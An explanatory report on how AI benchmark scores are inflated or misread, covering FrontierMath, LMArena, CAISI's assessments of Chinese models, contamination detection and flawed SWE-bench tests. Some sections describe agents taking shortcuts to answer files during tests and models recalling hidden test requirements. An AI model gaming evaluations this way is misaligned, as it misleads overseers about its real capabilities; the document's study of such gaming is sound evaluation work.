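The change of questions can't explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If all 29 were among the original 180, o3's score on those would be only 16%. If o3 could also solve all ten problems that Epoch had by then made public, and these too came from the original set, its score would be 22%.

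The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was "a different model" and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effect of the new model from that of the computing budget. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher score meant, but he suspected a combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and the most common answer counts.

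The 25% result was probably real, but it came from a version of the model that OpenAI never released. Outsiders therefore could not check it, and it did not apply to the model that customers could buy.

#### Who owned the questions

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except those for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing its involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

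Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. In its reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and a commenter urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. People at OpenAI denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development. A model that had memorised the solutions should have scored well above 10% in Epoch's test, but the test result is weak evidence about the December version of o3.

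A developer can pay for a test without biasing it. xAI later paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model, and Epoch disclosed this next to the results and said it publishes all results regardless of performance. The FrontierMath arrangement was worse because it stayed secret until the month of the announcement and gave one competitor the answers.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by user votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then calculates a rating for each model from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

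When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch text, reproduced by the programmer Willison, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put it in second place. The version people could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

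The published contests showed one reason for the difference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, so style was part of its advantage, but other changes must have mattered too.

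Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models and that the model's name included "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download. LMArena changed its rules afterwards. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

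*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. LMArena let a few large companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high, as in the last row of the table above. Meta's variants were surely not all equally good, so some of the gain from choosing the top scorer was real.

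Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. A developer can use this data to train a model for the kinds of prompts that appear there. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The group recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit the number of variants a company can test at once.

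### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

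CAISI ran V4 on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. Before drawing any conclusions, it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result. This check matters because a faulty setup could make any model look worse, but it can't rule out every fault. GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve tools, so a model could do well on it and still have trouble with CAISI's scaffold.

CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in five subjects. It said it had fixed the list in advance rather than choosing tests by their results. The questions in two of them were not public. One was PortBench, a CAISI-built benchmark in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles on which ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

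| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming | 78% | 60% | 44% |
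| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

On the first six tests, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. If CAISI had used only the first six, it would probably have agreed with DeepSeek that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6. The disagreement over two months or eight is therefore mostly about which tests to count, and CAISI found no false scores.

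#### Combining the tests into one number

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

- pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI took results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit them. This puts the models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. On that scale, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73% if its ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two points higher.

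CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error just under 30 points. Opus's 199-point lead over V4 means that its odds of solving a task are about three times as high. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

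CAISI measured the lag by plotting ability against release date for the best American and Chinese models and comparing the two trends. The American trend was about eight months ahead.

Giving a model a single ability score assumes that a model better at one kind of task is equally better at all the others. V4 doesn't fit that assumption well, since it beat Opus at mathematics but was far behind on puzzles, so its combined score depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond were V4's only tests in their subjects, so each carried a fifth of the total weight. Together with PortBench, they account for half of the weight among the nine tests.

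Hard tests also influence the estimate more than easy ones. In this model, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), so a task that V4 had a 45% chance of solving gives about six times as much information as one it had a 96% chance of solving. This weighting is sensible, because a test on which every model scores 96% can't distinguish between them, but it gives even more influence to the three tests on which V4 did badly.

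#### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which V4 did well. A critic could still say that CAISI chose tests that suited American models in the first place. DeepSeek also chose its own tests, and it did not have to commit to them beforehand.

V4 was far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public hacking challenges, as well as on non-public tests. Its weak results on the non-public tests are therefore not clear evidence that DeepSeek trained it on public test questions, or on very similar ones. CAISI had found a similar pattern in December 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi slightly beat GPT-5 on the mathematics test SMT 2025, with 93.1% against 91.8%, but scored only 40.0% against 73.5% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Chinese models may simply be weaker at some kinds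 of work that their developers' chosen benchmarks don't measure.

Scaffolds and budgets are a more serious worry. CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and the same limits, including 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, with some tokens counting more than others. It acknowledged that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers'. Equal conditions can still hurt some models more than others. Epoch found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had lost almost 25 points with an unsuitable one. CAISI did not publish V4's results with a second scaffold, so outsiders can't tell how much the scaffold affected its scores on PortBench and the hacking test. The objection applies less to ARC-AGI-2, where V4 was 17 points behind Opus, because CAISI did not list it among the tests with an agent budget.

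Vals AI later gave an August version of V4 Pro 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with CAISI's 74% for the original. The model, scaffold and budget all differed, so the scores don't show who was right. By then the test could hardly distinguish the leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had also warned in February that contamination was increasing.

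CAISI also works for a government that competes with China in AI, and its report doesn't discuss that conflict of interest. But some of its findings were favourable to DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered comparable in ability and price. V4's parameters are public, so anyone who distrusts CAISI can rerun the public benchmarks, but not PortBench, for which CAISI had not yet published a full description. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops others from checking the result.

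The evaluation is good evidence that V4 was weaker than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. The exact figure of eight months is less certain because it depends on the weights and the scaffold.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI compared its results with the developer's claims more explicitly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), where it printed Z.ai's claim beside its own finding. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had said that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with capability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that benchmark, about the same as V4, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

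Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It didn't calculate a lag from Z.ai's own figures, so GLM-5.2 has no equivalent of the two-month lag for V4.

As with V4, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's results, this time on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester with a different prompt might have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating. For the American models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but ordinary customers can't repeat it.

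The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much narrower. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested only the model's hacking skills and did not compare their results with Moonshot's claims. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

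The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark in its own assessment earlier that month.

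## Finding out whether a model had seen the answers

Rerunning a benchmark can't reveal contamination. Detecting it takes other methods, and all of them can miss real cases or raise false alarms.

### How test questions reach the training data

Developers train models on text from much of the web, where most benchmarks are publicly available. A crawler may collect a benchmark's files, or lecture notes and blog posts that reprint its questions with solutions. Test questions can also get into fine-tuning data. Reddy and Karmakar note in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) that some developers put them there on purpose to raise their scores. No one can tell from the resulting model whether the developer was careless or dishonest.

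A developer can also raise a score by training on new problems that imitate the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for training on the actual test questions. Either way, the score overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) directly measured how having a test in the training data affects a model's score. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch on data that included a known number of copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply, in some cases to nearly 100%.

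The team then made two new versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and the other with new numbers in the same wording. On both, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost nothing. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, too few to solve such problems anyway, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from seeing a test.

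The figure of 100 copies doesn't carry over to large models either. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the training data for the largest model in the experiment. They would be about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3. But the larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies.

Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of memorisation, as did raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen few copies or none. One unlucky token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and this is more likely in a long solution.

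### Searching the training data

Researchers use five main methods to detect contamination:

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | How much of a question's wording appears in it | Misses paraphrases |
| Membership test | The model's token probabilities | How predictable the model finds the question | Ordinary text is predictable too |
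| Completion | Access to the model | Whether it can supply a missing part of the question | Some endings are easy to guess |
| New or reworded questions | A matching set of questions | The drop in accuracy | The new questions may be harder |
| Comparison by date | Publication dates and the end date of the training data | The drop in accuracy on later questions | Later questions may be harder |

The most direct method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test questions. The tester breaks each question into runs of, say, eight consecutive words and counts how many of those runs appear in the data. Short runs match common phrases, while long ones miss copies with small changes. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that published studies have used different lengths, so their results aren't directly comparable. The search can also miss a paraphrased question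 in the training data that still raises the model's score.

Outsiders can't do this search for most models because the developers keep the training data private. OLMo 2, an earlier model from the fully open OLMo family, is an exception. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, took a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and looked for it in OLMo 2's training data. The passage appeared there for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to use. Only 8% of the passages appeared in a large collection of ordinary web text, so most of the copies were probably in data that the developers chose for its mathematics.

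Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU and flagged 13.8%, for which the results contained the right answer and a good part of the question. This shows that the flagged questions were online, but not that any particular model had trained on them. They also estimated that contamination added three to five points to models' scores. That figure is an assumption rather than a measured difference, because they got it by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4.

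### Testing how familiar the text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it should find text from its training data easier to predict. A membership test calculates how predictable a passage is:

- familiarity = average of log p(token | preceding tokens)

The tester then checks whether the benchmark's questions score higher than similar text the model has not seen. Some versions average the scores of only the least predictable tokens.

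Models also assign high probabilities to conventional writing they haven't seen. Braun describes an evaluation by Duan and colleagues in which tests of this kind barely beat guessing on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Other studies reported better results, but many compared older texts with newer ones. Das and colleagues could tell such groups apart without using the model, because the topics and style had changed.

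Oren and colleagues found a way around this problem. If a model has never seen a benchmark's file, the questions should be no more predictable to it in their published order than in any other. The tester shuffles the questions, say, 999 times and measures how predictable each version is to the model, including the original. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable. Such a result is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but the test misses questions that the model saw one at a time or in a different order.

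Braun tried to detect contamination from a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a question. One result seemed significant, with a 0.0075 probability of arising by chance. After Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction applied to the data, the probability rose to 0.0745, too high to support a conclusion. The method found no contamination even in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

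### Asking the model to finish the question

Outsiders can run a completion test without seeing the model's probabilities. They give the model the beginning of a question and check whether it can supply the rest. Anand cites a test by Wu and colleagues, who gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for almost none of those published after its training.

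Anand then measured how often the test raises false alarms, using seven open-weight models. All seven were trained before the 2026 AIME mathematics contest took place, so any match on its problems had to be a false alarm. When the models received 40% or 60% of a problem, none reproduced the rest exactly. When they received 80%, they did so in 6.2% of cases. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to guess after 80% of the text.

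Short endings caused false alarms on MATH-500 too. Anand used a looser measure there, which accepts a completion with most of the right words in the right order. It flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing.

Comparing unrelated models helps separate memory from good guessing. If models from several families can finish a problem, its ending is probably predictable. After discounting such cases, Anand still flagged 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with at most 1.6% for the models from other families. There was therefore still evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had seen the test.

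The test also seems to miss contamination after further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems, but a small distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it reproduced only 2.6%. The distilled model may still benefit from what the original memorised, though nobody has shown that it does. Anand also cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a short stage of reinforcement learning hid earlier contamination from detectors. When the contamination came from fine-tuning a reasoning model on worked solutions, the detectors did little better than chance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, particularly after a lot of post-training.

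Tests that remove a single word are even less reliable. Reddy and Karmakar removed either a word from an MMLU question or one of its wrong answers, and found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions on average. They compared the success rate for missing words with that of random guessing, which would almost never succeed. But a reader who had never seen the question could often guess the word from the rest of the sentence, so much of the 72.5% may not reflect memorisation.

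### Base models that recite whole tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a test that is much harder to pass by guessing. The researchers gave each base model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format. They counted how many of these matched the text, options and reference answer of another benchmark question that was not in the prompt.

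They tested four open-weight models from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of some of the benchmarks that each model recited:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
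| GPQA-Main (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their published order and even reproduced a spelling mistake. This is hard to explain unless HumanEval was in its training data. This output can't show whether anyone included the problems deliberately, and the companies' reasons are unknown.

Even this strict test produces false alarms. All four models appeared to recite 13–14% of WinoGrande, because its questions come in pairs of almost identical sentences and a model that sees one can easily write the other. The scores of zero don't prove that the models never trained on the questions, either. A model can train on a text without being able to recite it, and Anand found that MATH-500 problems are common in at least one large training set.

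### From leaked questions to inflated scores

The researchers also calculated an Anti-Hack score, which counts every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, while the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost 1.5 and 1.3. The score is a lower limit on what the models can do, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

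The published figures for GSM8K allow a fairer comparison. ERNIE scored 91.2% on the whole test and 17.2% after the researchers took away credit for recited questions. The recited questions therefore contributed the other 74.0 points:

| Questions | Share of the test | Points they contributed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | 80.1% | 74.0 | 92% |
| Not recited | 19.9% | 17.2 | 86% |
| All | 100% | 91.2 | 91% |

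If ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite reflects its real ability, contamination added about five points to its score, far less than the 74 points that the Anti-Hack score removes. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 99% for recited questions and 97% for the others. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved every problem, including the few it hadn't recited.

Even the five points may not come from contamination. A question counts as recited only if the model reproduces all of it, which is easier for short questions, and short questions are often easier to solve. Suppose a clean model scored 90% on the questions that ERNIE recited and 84% on the rest. It would have the same six-point gap without having memorised anything. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the clean model's gap:

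- effect of contamination ≈ suspect model's gap − clean model's gap

In this example the result is zero. The researchers did not publish the other models' accuracy on ERNIE's two groups of questions, so outsiders can't make the correction from the published figures.

The comparison can also underestimate the effect. If ERNIE trained on all of GSM8K but recited only 80% of it, it had also seen the remaining questions, which the comparison treats as clean. The study is convincing evidence that ERNIE saw the tests, but it doesn't establish how much this helped.

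*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an older result as evidence of contamination. Riddell, Ni and Cohan found that models did far better on programming problems that closely resembled text in the training data than on those that resembled it least, with reported gaps of 32% to 62.5%. But problems that resemble a lot of existing text are usually routine, so some of the gap probably reflects difficulty.

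### Writing a fresh test

The best way to estimate the effect on a score is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The standard example is GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems commissioned to match those in GSM8K on three measures: the share that people solve, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. A model that can do this kind of mathematics should score about the same on both tests. If one model scores much lower on GSM1k while others don't, it has probably memorised GSM8K or trained on close imitations of it.

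For a model that is about 85% accurate, a three-point drop could easily be chance, even with 1,000 questions in each test. Matching the tests for difficulty is also imperfect, since people and models don't always find the same questions hard. If the new test is harder, models that haven't seen the answers should also score lower on it, so testing several models shows how much of the drop is due to harder questions.

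Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can change how hard they are. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new wording, and to 54.5% when the questions also described things indirectly instead of naming them. GPT-4o did nine points better on its own rewording. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, so something probably went wrong in the test. Another table in the paper gives the average for the original questions as 66.0%. The experiment is too small and inconsistent to show how much the models relied on memory.

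Programming tasks raise the same difficulty. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have been tuned to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Scores from a model trained before DeepSWE existed would help separate the two explanations.

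Comparing a model's results on old and new questions can reveal signs of memorisation without any need to rewrite the questions. In an early case, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite this as a sign of memorisation. Luck can't plausibly explain the result, because if age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the old ones is 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty could explain it, so the comparison is conclusive only if the two sets are equally hard.

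A newly published question may closely resemble one that was already online. Anand mentions that researchers found this for several AIME 2025 problems, with similar ones online before the contest. The tester also has to know when the model's training data ends, including any data added in post-training.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed the original SWE-bench and removed faulty problems. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination, and it advised other developers to stop too.

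OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 problems for faults, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the task description. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

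The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked problems that its model found hard, so the figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Some of the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may be faulty too.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

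OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the correct fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For certain problems, all three models reproduced the fix or exact wording from the description:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a short piece of the description.
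- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix when it had only the problem's identification number.

These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen parts of the benchmark. OpenAI did not say what share of the problems each model remembered, so the examples can't show which model gained most.

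Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while contamination, where the model has already seen the solutions, raises it. Contamination helps most on problems with these faulty tests. For example, a test may require the exact function name used in the original fix. A model that remembers the fix can use that name and pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it fails.

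This makes very high scores hard to interpret. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score no more than 83.6%, but Claude Opus 5 later scored 97% on Vals AI's leaderboard. Opus 5 therefore failed at most 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 unless someone had corrected the tests. It may have memorized the fixes. It may also be better than o3 at inferring from the surrounding code what the maintainers would want. OpenAI called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so a stronger model might be able to solve some of them.

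OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice too within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. Software flagged 286 as suspicious, and two separate reviews followed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%), and software engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. This lower range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because a broken task can also be too easy. In 4% to 9% of the tasks, depending on the OpenAI review, the main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete solutions.

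Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions without saying which tasks were faulty. A list of those tasks would let outsiders recalculate every model's score on the sound ones. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic continue to publish their own coding scores while acknowledging signs of memorisation in footnotes.

Some newer models appear to remember the hidden tests themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro approached tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents that work on a computer's command line. In 9 of 63 tasks, the model mentioned a requirement that it had not been given and that looked like it came from the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so once. One task asked for a four-part choral harmony without specifying how high or low each voice could go. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included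 all four vocal ranges used in the hidden tests.

Some of these cases may be false alarms, because a music student might have guessed those ranges and an automatic judge counted the cases. An earlier audit found stronger evidence. The model kept following one of the hidden rules after testers changed a task file to contradict it.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with access to the web or to files on the test computer may find the answers during the test, even if its training data didn't contain them. Using new questions doesn't prevent this if the agent can access the answer key.

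Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, searched for shortcuts, such as a file of answers, in the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. They used a language model to judge whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether using it earned the agent credit. Software then checked that the evidence the language model cited was in the records. All three conditions matter, because a file of answers doesn't affect the score if the agent never opens it.

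Looking things up is often a legitimate part of the task. An agent that repairs software is supposed to read the project's files, but if one of them contains the finished repair, the test no longer measures whether the agent could have written it. In one benchmark, the task was to find an efficient sorting method, and the best solution was already public. The agent submitted that solution, showed no sign of having tried to find its own, and received full marks.

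The team found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a science benchmark, and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab. These are only two of the 15 benchmarks, so the figures don't show how often agents take shortcuts overall. Where the team could compare scores with and without the shortcut, they differed by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. These cases may not be typical.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to find the answers during a test by restricting web access and keeping the answers off the test computer. To find out whether an agent cheated in a past test, an outsider needs the full record of what it did, not just the final score and the model's parameters.

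### Keeping the questions secret

Held-out tests, such as the non-public ones CAISI used on DeepSeek V4, avoid contamination only if nobody leaks the questions. Secrecy also does little to build public confidence if an interested party has the answers, as OpenAI did for most of FrontierMath.

Truong and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, an American university admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test is meant to measure and how well scores predict university grades. The researchers recommend that AI benchmarks also keep their questions secret and make their design public. Outsiders could then judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, though they would still have to trust the organisation running it to write sound questions and mark them fairly.

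That trust is harder to justify if the organisation earns money from the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that a benchmark's owner might favour paying clients. They consider the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) more neutral. NIST tests companies' face-recognition software on data the companies never see and publishes the results.

Anyone who tests a model through a paid API has to send the full text of every question to the developer's computers. The developer could store the questions and train on them, so even a secret test may be safe to use only once. Testers can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, or they can write new ones for every round. If the model is open-weight, they can avoid the risk by running it on their own computers.

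Some developers now report scores on their own secret tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it announced a score of 73.1% on its internal programming benchmark, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe the questions or how it had checked them. Other developers can't train on a test they have never seen, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI that it did not train its own models on the test.

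## Checking claimed discoveries and competition results

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, because the proof contains the whole argument. They can also run a published program or recompute a numerical record. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a benchmark containing only problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and for which a computer program can verify a proposed solution.

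A correct result may not be new, and even if it is, the people who worked with the model may have contributed a lot to it. Outsiders have to search the literature to find out whether a result is new. Working out how much the AI did usually requires records that only the developer has.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean, the one OpenAI uses for its mathematical results, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. The author states the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a shared library or adding new ones. The author then writes the proof as a series of instructions, which Lean turns into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person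 or a model wrote it.

The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written independent checkers, and the Lean website lists a public benchmark that compares them. A more common problem is an incomplete proof. An author can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will continue with only a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry" and concluded that every step was verified. That conclusion also requires checking the axioms, because an author could avoid "sorry" by declaring the difficult step to be an axiom. Lean will list the axioms behind any theorem on request.

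Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. Suppose someone claims to have found positive whole numbers for which a³ + b³ = c³, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. If the author leaves the word "positive" out of the formal statement, Lean will correctly accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a proof. A person has to notice the omission. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but in advanced mathematics it may depend on pages of definitions that only a specialist can judge.

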